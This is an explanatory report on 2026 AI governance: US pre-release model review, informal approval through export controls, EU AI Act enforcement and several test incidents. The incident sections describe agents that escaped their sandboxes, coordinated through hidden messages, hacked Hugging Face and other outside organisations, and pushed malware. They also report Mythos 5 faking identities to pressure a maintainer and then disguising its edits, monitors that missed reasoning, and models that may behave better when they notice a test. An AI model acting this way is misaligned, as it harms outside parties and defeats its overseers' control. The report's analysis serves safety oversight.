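On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites AI developers to let federal agencies examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. On the first day of his second term, Trump had cancelled Biden's reporting rules for such models. A month later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The administration changed course mainly because of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview.

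### What Mythos changed

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners because it was so good at breaking into computer systems. That month, Britain's AISI found that the model could complete a simulated attack on a small company, which no earlier model had done. Officials who had dismissed talk of loss of control found the danger of AI hacking easier to accept, since testers could demonstrate it and banks were an obvious target.

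The government wanted to use Anthropic's Mythos model as well as contain it. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, staff at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, tested Mythos and admired how fast it found security flaws. The White House was preparing guidance to let agencies use it, although the administration had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. The White House also asked Anthropic not to give the model to more customers, because it feared that the model would reach the wrong people and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the new customers and the government. No law allowed the White House to enforce this request. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

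Officials disagreed about what should replace it. TechCentral.ie describes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as one of the "AI hawks", who wanted to do everything possible to keep the technology from China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, wanted companies to voluntarily give the government a first look. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reported that Bessent also thought the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was moving too slowly. The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies fought over who would do the testing. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports that CAISI's testing announcements disappeared from its parent agency's website during this dispute.

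### The cancelled signing

The White House invited the heads of the leading AI companies to watch Trump sign an executive order on AI on 21 May, then cancelled the signing about three hours beforehand. The draft would have let agencies see models up to 90 days before release. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, by then an outside adviser, had spoken to Trump since the previous evening. Trump said he did not want to "get in the way of" America's lead over China.

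The industry and Trump's own movement were both divided over the order. OpenAI supported it, according to Semafor. Days before the planned signing, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had urged the president to make testing mandatory.

Sacks had warned that a voluntary review could harden into licensing and slow American companies down. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, answered that the draft was about as mild as a federal response could be. Without it, they argued, the government would still get involved, but through private channels and on terms that changed with each case. They accepted that a company that took part might release its model later than a rival that didn't. They also doubted that CAISI had enough staff, citing a recent period when developers released six models in three months. If that pace continued, the average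 number of models under review at once would be:

models under review = models released per month × months each review lasts

At two models a month, a 90-day review would mean six at a time. A 30-day review would mean two.

Trump signed the executive order 12 days after the cancellation. According to *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, senior aides persuaded him that the administration could not put off a framework indefinitely. They cut 90 days to 30 but changed little else in the text.

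### What the order says

Most of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns cyber defence. It gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening federal networks and required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies could coordinate finding software flaws and releasing patches. Section 3 covers the review of models.

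It applies to any "covered frontier model", a class defined by "advanced cyber capabilities". The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, had 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for measuring those capabilities. The NSA's director sets the threshold after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

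The order has no compute threshold, so it can cover a model that used fewer than 10^26 operations. This avoids the problem that Kaplan's disclosure created for California's law. But the benchmarks are secret, so developers cannot tell from public information whether the order covers a model and have to ask.

A participating developer first asks whether its unfinished model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules that protect the developer's trade secrets and the model's files. The developer and officials then choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who can use the model early to find and repair weaknesses in their systems.

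Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, although news reports usually describe them as coming before public release. The order does not limit how long those partners may have the model before everyone else, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days. Testers get at most 30 days, while the EU's code of practice suggests at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, for outside evaluation.

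The order does not specify what officials should do if a test goes badly. Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Section 5(a), a standard clause in executive orders, preserves whatever authority agencies already have by law. The order therefore neither adds to nor reduces the government's power to block a release.

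Under another section, the attorney general must prioritise prosecuting people who use AI, including agents, to break into computers. This addresses misuse, but it would not help with the sales-report agent in the earlier example, because nobody told it to break in.

### CAISI and the intelligence agencies

The intelligence agencies had won most of the argument over who would judge models. The order does not mention CAISI, which the administration had chosen in 2025 as industry's main contact for testing. It gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through CAISI's parent agency, NIST.

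CAISI continued testing. It had signed further agreements with leading developers earlier in 2026, and in June its staff were still holding technical meetings with officials and companies. In July, CAISI and AISI examined the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3. But CAISI's chief resigned that month, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. Giving the NSA the lead makes sense for cyberattacks, since it has specialists and secret information that CAISI lacks. This arrangement also moves the central judgement to an agency that publishes little about its work.

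### The framework nobody outside could read

On 3 August an official confirmed that the administration had finished the voluntary framework, which was due on 1 August. The White House would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It also did not reveal the testing metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

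The next day, representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, went to the White House to review the document. The fullest account is 高 (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese financial news service Yicai. They discussed whether they needed another meeting to settle details, which casts some doubt on how final the framework was. Cairncross, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick shared the work, with no single department in charge.

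Attending the meeting did not commit a company to anything, and the White House did not name any company that had joined. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the framework was still unpublished. The accord that companies signed with the White House later that month is a separate agreement.

One detail of the review became public when *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that open-weight models would be exempt. The exemption is hard to justify on security grounds, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after release. It probably makes little immediate difference, since the best open-weight models are Chinese and their developers would be unlikely to hand them to the NSA. It will matter more if American open-weight models catch up. Trump's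 advisers said the exemption would apply for the time being.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published list of hacking tests would help attackers and let developers train models to pass them. These reasons don't apply to the rules for choosing trusted partners, the length of each stage or how a company can challenge a decision. In September The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described a scramble to join the partner programme, whose workings were obscure to people outside the administration. If a bank gets a new model a month before its competitors, it can repair its systems first, so the government gives its chosen partners something valuable.

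### Releases the government restricted

Before agencies finished the framework, the government had already intervened three times in the release of new models.

| Model | Government action | Legal basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Asked Anthropic in spring not to widen access | None | Anthropic had already limited access itself |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Required a licence from 12 June before any foreign national could use them | Export-control law | Requirement lifted on 30 June |
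| GPT-5.6 | Asked OpenAI in June to begin with a few approved customers | None | Cleared for broad release by 8 July |

Anthropic had released Fable 5, a more limited version of Mythos 5, to the public days before the Commerce Department's letter arrived. Amazon had raised safety concerns about Anthropic with Bessent, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). In the letter, which Lutnick signed, the department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to share either model with any foreign national anywhere in the world.

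*U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, a report by Cyber Security News, explains the legal basis for the controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on new technologies that are essential to national security. The department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company by notifying it directly instead of publishing a rule for the whole industry. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. A company with millions of users cannot easily check every user's nationality, and Anthropic shut off both models for all users, including Americans.

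Anthropic disagreed with how the government handled the matter but complied. On 26 June the government let it offer Mythos 5 to about 100 companies and federal agencies. Four days later Lutnick wrote that the models no longer needed a licence, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports.

OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month and had planned an open launch. Quartz (2026) reports that the national cyber director's office and the White House science office asked the company, but did not order it, to stagger the release. On 26 June OpenAI gave the model to around 20 companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI sent the government a list and got feedback, but its executives could not explain how approval worked, according to WIRED's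 *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

The GPT-5.6 release closely followed the sequence in the June order. The government had access for about a month, and then selected partners had access for a period. OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary but said that government control over access should not "become the long-term default" (quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Restricts Access to Latest AI Models at US Government Request*).

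### Voluntary by law, approval in practice

In August 2026 *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called the framework "voluntary" in name only. Later that year the newsletter Transformer wrote that a new licensing bill would formalise the administration's current approach. This seems to contradict an order that expressly rules out licensing.

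The two descriptions are compatible. Under the order, a developer can refuse to show the government a model and release it anyway, but the Commerce Department can then use its export powers, which the order left intact. It used them against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order. Two weeks later, OpenAI had no legal duty to limit GPT-5.6, but it had just seen a competitor lose its two best models overnight. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, called this a "soft compliance system", in which a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a national security risk.

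"Informal approval" describes this arrangement more accurately than "licensing". A licensing rule would require every developer of a covered model to wait for permission under published criteria. In summer 2026 the government instead intervened when a particular model alarmed it. The public evidence for June and July concerns two companies, whose models the government cleared within weeks. It shows that the White House could delay a release, but not that every frontier model needed its consent.

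The legal basis is also narrow, because export controls restrict only who may receive a technology. They would not stop a company from running a dangerous agent internally with American staff on American servers, and a company that could verify its customers' citizenship might keep selling to Americans. The government's requests have no legal force, and companies comply with them to avoid a worse response.

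Critics of the arrangement accept part of the case for it. Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, argued in the spring that private companies should not decide alone how to release models with abilities that affect national security. The Center for American Progress conceded that the action against Anthropic might have been legitimate and another administration might have done the same. An informal system can also respond within days, while Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier models.

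The main objection is that outsiders cannot tell a security decision from a political one. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the supply chain label when it restricted the company's models. The Center for American Progress imagines officials naming one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the other. Nothing suggests this has happened, but no public rule would prevent it. Five Democratic senators asked the White House in the summer to explain its criteria and its grounds for restricting Anthropic's models. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EINPresswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026)).

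Sacks was partly right to predict that voluntary review would turn into something like licensing, but the strongest restriction came from a 2018 law that the government could have used without Trump's order. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned that without a settled process, the government would improvise decisions under pressure. In June there was still no such process, because the order had given agencies until August to design one.

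### How this differs from British testing

AISI also depends on voluntary access, but it publishes much more, including scores for named models. When a model completes one of AISI's simulated attacks, a hospital or a bank can read the result and adjust its defences. The American benchmarks and threshold are classified, and the government shares assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A company that is not a trusted partner may not learn that the government is worried about a model until the model becomes unavailable.

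The American review is also narrower, because Section 3 covers only cyber capabilities. CAISI's wider mission includes biological and chemical weapons, but a model that was dangerous only in those fields would not meet the order's definition. AISI's tests also cover self-replication and unauthorised attacks. The NSA's benchmarks should still detect some of the skills an escaping agent would need, such as breaking into a server, but they would miss a model's tendency to use those skills unasked. The timing is also a problem for autonomy risk, because the 30 days come shortly before release, when the developer may already have been running the model internally for months.

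Neither AISI nor the American testers can themselves delay a release after a bad result. But the US Commerce Department can restrict a model within a day, as it did with Anthropic, and Britain has no comparable power in its AI policy. The department's power gives American test results more force, but it also gives developers a reason to be careful about what they show testers. British officials can promise that AISI will not shut down a model because of a frank disclosure, but American officials cannot credibly promise the same.

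## AI agents that broke into outside systems, summer 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AISI disclosed that AI agents had acted against computer systems unrelated to their assignments. In the most serious cases, the agents were taking a cybersecurity test called capture-the-flag, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The testers had told the agents to attack the practice system, but the agents targeted real companies and people outside the test.

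### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require a model to exploit a software flaw. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of these tasks, and some may have no known solution. The company meant to keep the agents off the internet and separate from one another. But it had not applied all the safeguards its public products have, and it was not running the monitors that check models' written reasoning on these tests.

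The agents, mostly copies of an internal research model, found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet, then searched for answers. On 9 July one of them took over an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) linked that application to the project behind ExploitGym. Over the following days, agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

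The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. Most had already got the correct flag by cheating, but they had read that the test would also check how they found it, which OpenAI's version did not do. Some agents refused to take part after reading the others' messages. One agent paused, reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, then went ahead when another posted "GO".

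Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, according to Bailey's *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (2026). OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. The company linked its agents to the intrusion the next day and said so publicly on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation.

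OpenAI could have noticed much sooner, because one of its teams had seen an agent using the improvised message system and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports the company's finding that its training may have reinforced some of the behaviour.

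### Three organisations and three Claude models

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records, starting on 23 July. By the next day the company had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three began as capture-the-flag exercises in an environment built by Irregular, an outside testing company. The instructions described the environment to the models as a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. The models had their usual safety training, but the filters and monitoring that guard against misuse were off.

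A different model was responsible for each incident:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the company was real and continued anyway.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, a public library of Python programs. In about an hour, 15 real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems.
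- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reported the account the next day. The two organisations Anthropic could reach had not noticed the intrusions. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It reported in September that it had since searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

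### AISI's July test

AISI was comparing two simulated networks by running seven models on them 122 times in all. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. The instructions listed which networks the agents could attack, but did not specify how they could use the internet, as OpenAI (2026) notes. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules.

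Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. Claude Mythos 5 took the other 17, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

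The challenger was Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, who warned the maintainer. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that the agent used a fake account to try to discredit him. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on people being alert.

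AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July and shut down all the runs within about an hour. The institute published its account on 4 August. According to The Record, the incidents at AISI and the two companies raised questions about liability and disclosure standards. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic called its model's behaviour severe.

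### US government websites

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the agents had read public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission sites and public Census Bureau data. OpenAI found no sign that they had used the commission's accounts or changed its data. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was reviewing its agents' internet use during training and evaluation. The safeguards on its public products may therefore not have applied. The tasks the agents were working on are unclear.

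The only reported attempt to break in was a crude attack on the website of the Education Department's civil rights office by agents apparently from OpenAI. Transluce, an AI research lab, found evidence of the attempt on the open web. The attack failed, and the department found no effect on its systems. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* that former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents might intrude on government systems.

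OpenAI's agents read public pages on government websites, which is much less serious than the Hugging Face incident, even if a site's rules forbid automated visits. Headlines such as CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* can make the two sound alike. More worryingly, Transluce also saw suspicious activity aimed at other federal and state agencies, but could not clearly attribute some of it to OpenAI. A reporting rule is hard to apply when nobody knows whose agent was responsible.

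### Replaying the attack

During AISI's test, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if the testers had invented them. If this was a mistake, better instructions might solve the problem, so AISI replayed the attack with different information to see what would make the model stop. Six AISI researchers, working with Anthropic, published the results in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026).

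A model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, so the software behind a long-running agent periodically replaces the agent's history with a summary. For the experiment, the researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test.

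The researchers used each version of the summary in two ways. In one, the model continued its task for up to 50 turns while a simulator with no internet access made up the results of its actions. In the other, they asked the model directly whether the attack would harm a real person and whether the rules allowed it. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, or 225 per model. They counted preparing an attack as continuing it.

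With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it kept attacking when it resumed the task. With the full 16 clarifications, it kept attacking in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it kept attacking in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

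Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack even though they answered, when asked, that it would do harm. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models.

Mythos 5 also gave more bad arguments than the other models did for thinking the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained a file meant for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured continuing the attack.

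A second experiment tested whether this happened outside the original incident. In 100 invented scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 8% or fewer. These rates depend heavily on the scenario. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 made such attempts in 1% or fewer of the runs, but in Anthropic's simulation of its own PyPI incident they took harmful actions about 30% of the time, and Mythos 5 did so roughly 80% of the time.

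### What the replay says about intent

The replay is good evidence against the simplest explanation, that Mythos 5 attacked only because it had mistaken a real person for a fictional one. When the researchers changed the information in the summary, the model's answers changed but its actions did not. In Anthropic's experiments on the PyPI incident, clearer signs that the internet was real similarly made little difference to what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

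The replay cannot establish what the model believed in July. Answering a direct question is different from spending hours on a task, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its actions. The replays were also simulations, so a model that treated the maintainer as simulated was correct. This problem was worst for GPT-6 Astra, which said in 89% of its runs in the second experiment that the results of its actions were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore left it out of their main analysis of the replay.

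Järviniemi and colleagues prefer to explain Mythos 5's attacks as "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish its task. This fits the results better than malice does, since every attack served the assigned goal, and the evidence does not show that the model intended to hurt anyone. The researchers suspect that training rewarded this habit, but they lacked the training records to check.

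The lower scores of newer Claude models are encouraging but hard to interpret, because those models were much more likely to recognise that they were being tested. Their behaviour may have improved, or they may just have been more careful during the test.

### Who had to be told about Hugging Face

The Hugging Face case shows how the reporting rules would have worked. Times in the table are measured from 20 July, the day OpenAI linked the break-in to its agents.

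| Rule | Time allowed | Deadline | Who had to be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, had it been in force | 72 hours | 23 July | Probably nobody |
| EU code of practice | 5 days | 25 July | The AI Office, if the code covered the test |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | 4 August | Nobody |
| Britain | No AI reporting law | None | Nobody |

California had said the break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold. New York's law would probably have made no difference either. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". He was discussing a later disclosure about OpenAI agents and a German wiki, but the same problem arises with the Hugging Face break-in, in which nobody was hurt.

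The EU code fits the case best because it does not require an injury, but whether the AI Act applied to an internal research model is disputed. GPT-5.6 Sol also played a smaller part in the break-in, and the US government had cleared GPT-5.6 for broad release by 8 July. This makes it harder to treat the whole episode as internal research.

OpenAI had told Hugging Face and the public by 21 July, before any of these deadlines. But a company can leave whatever it chooses out of a public announcement, unlike a first report, whose contents are prescribed by the code. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, 37 days after making the connection.

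On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident after agents overloaded an internal service to which they had already gained administrator access. If that was a serious breach and OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, the code required a report by 10 July. The agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Officials could hardly have prevented that with a day's notice, but writing the report might have led OpenAI to examine more closely what its agents were doing.

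The time between discovery and disclosure also varied in the other cases. Anthropic told the affected organisations three days after identifying its incidents and told the public after six days, which was one day over the code's limit if the code applied. AISI took six days to tell OpenAI about GPT-5.6 Sol's actions. The longest delay was before discovery, as Anthropic did not find its January incident until August.

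How a company classifies an event can also affect how quickly it discloses it. OpenAI treated the Hugging Face episode as a security incident and disclosed it the day after making the connection. It classified the German wiki episode, in which agents had used the site to get around restrictions, as misalignment. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, the company conceded that its disclosure practices for misalignment "need to expand" and said the industry had no clear standard.

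### Loss of control or poor test security

In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The software developer Willison (2026) took a similar view of AISI's test, writing that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies" with the safety filters off. On this view, the main remedy is better engineering, with sealed test networks, live monitoring and stricter standards for outside testers.

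OpenAI's results support this. In later tests, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. The company also found that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

A gap in test security let the agents reach outside computers, but it doesn't explain why they attacked them. In September, after studying the incidents more closely, Anthropic changed its view and blamed biased reasoning and recklessness. It also said it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot" that showed loss-of-control incidents were possible.

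Whether the incidents count as loss of control depends on the definition. People could still shut the agents down, so none was a permanent loss, and most look like the "deviations" in Stix and colleagues' scale. The Hugging Face incident was more serious because ten days passed between the first outside break-in and OpenAI's alert. OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any point during those days, but it didn't know it needed to. The EU code's definition, based on whether people can "reliably" direct a model, fits this case better than one based on whether they can switch it off.

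The two explanations are hardest to separate when it comes to monitoring. Anthropic found that its live blocking monitors would have caught the behaviour in its incidents. But another monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed Mythos 5's PyPI attack because it accepted the model's bad arguments that the target was simulated. Better monitoring can therefore fail because of the same flaw in the model that it is meant to catch.

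UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm no matter how a model behaves. That is the right standard for a laboratory, but it is much harder to apply when customers need their agents to use the internet. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, and the safeguards on commercial products make it less likely. But OpenAI expects open-weight models to reach comparable abilities soon, and anyone who downloads them can run them without the developer's safeguards.

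## The EU's first enforcement steps, August to December 2026

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. These developers had owed duties under the Act for a year, but the Commission could not previously fine them or compel them to answer questions. On 21 July OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and on 30 July Anthropic had published its account of how its models hacked three organisations. By early December the Commission had sent formal questions to both companies and was deciding whether to open investigations.

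### What the Commission can do

The powers cover foreign developers as well as European ones, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The current text of Article 91 of the Act, on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, allows the Commission to ask a provider for the documents the Act requires it to draw up, and for anything else needed to judge whether it complies. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for a false or incomplete answer. A company's lawyers can reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they say.

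Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the office can do this if the information it got under Article 91 is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, its group of outside experts. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and can request access to the model through an API (a connection that lets one program use another) or other technical means, including source code.

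According to The EU AI Act Newsletter, Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission can order a provider to add safeguards only after an evaluation has raised a serious and well-founded concern about systemic risk. A provider can avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. These orders are limited as a control on autonomy risk, because withdrawing a model from the market stops customers from using it but does not clearly stop the developer from running it on its own servers.

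Fines come under Article 101. The maximum depends on turnover, which means a company's worldwide revenue in the previous financial year:

maximum fine = 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher

A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. For a provider with a turnover of €100 million, 3% would be only €3 million, so the maximum would be €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. The 3% limit is the higher of the two only when turnover exceeds €500 million. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

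According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine a provider for breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer a request or answering it misleadingly, refusing access to a model, or disobeying an order under Article 93. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and it must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply before it decides. It must also take account of promises the provider made under a code of practice. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

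A company that ignores the Commission's questions probably won't be fined at once. The Commission can send a second request first, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's break-ins happened before Article 101 began to apply on 2 August, and EU law generally forbids penalties that did not exist at the time of the conduct. A fine would therefore probably have to rest on something that continued after that date, such as an inadequate risk assessment, or on a misleading answer to the Commission's questions.

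### From voluntary documents to formal questions

Before August, the AI Office depended on the information companies chose to give it. Earlier in the year, the Commission had sought information about the systemic risks of Anthropic's Claude Mythos before the model's release, according to a Courthouse News report summarised in Tech Jacks Solutions' *EU Commission Opens Formal AI Act Inquiry Into Anthropic's Unreleased Mythos Model*. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents. The office judged the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report described in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

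The Commission first used its new powers in the last week of August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about safety and security. She did not name them. The Commission asked how they would prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with safety advice from outside, and how they monitored a model's use after release. The Commission sent no questions to some developers because it had already been in close contact with them. It also asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules.

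In September attention turned to incidents that companies had not reported. OpenAI had notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face break-in, but independent researchers revealed that its agents had also targeted RubyGems, an online library of software packages, in May. The researchers alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company had not filed an incident report. OpenAI said its agents had used the library for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' allegation. OpenAI had also not reported its agents' use of a German wiki.

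Neither omission was necessarily a breach. The Hugging Face break-in was the most serious of OpenAI's known incidents, and the company may have read the duty to report "serious" incidents narrowly. But the omission in the RubyGems case meant that officials learned of the allegation from outsiders, four months after the event.

On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control, recursive self-improvement, and whether people can still monitor what models do. The experts told Virkkunen that leading developers were investing in ever more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices, and that many incidents might go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which closely follows the Euronews report. The same day Virkkunen said the existing AI Act was adequate to deal with rogue agents (The News International's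 *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026)).

Five days later Virkkunen told an AI summit in Dublin that the AI Office had begun enforcing the rules, again without naming any company. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic that day. The subjects Virkkunen listed (security, outside evaluation and monitoring) match the August questions, so the two companies may have received their requests in August, though later coverage dates them to October. The Commission also wanted more detail about the break-ins and asked whether they had affected EU-based organisations.

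OpenAI and Anthropic both replied. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. On 6 December *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information", and reported that it was assessing the answers. At that point the Commission had announced no formal investigation and accused neither company of a breach.

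### The case that tests are outside the Act

The companies' best defence is that the break-ins happened during tests. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) also excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research and development, but this is harder for a commercial developer to use because its research models are usually steps towards a product.

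The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* reproduces, also contains a research exception. If that exception covers the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI owed no duties under Article 55 for that model.

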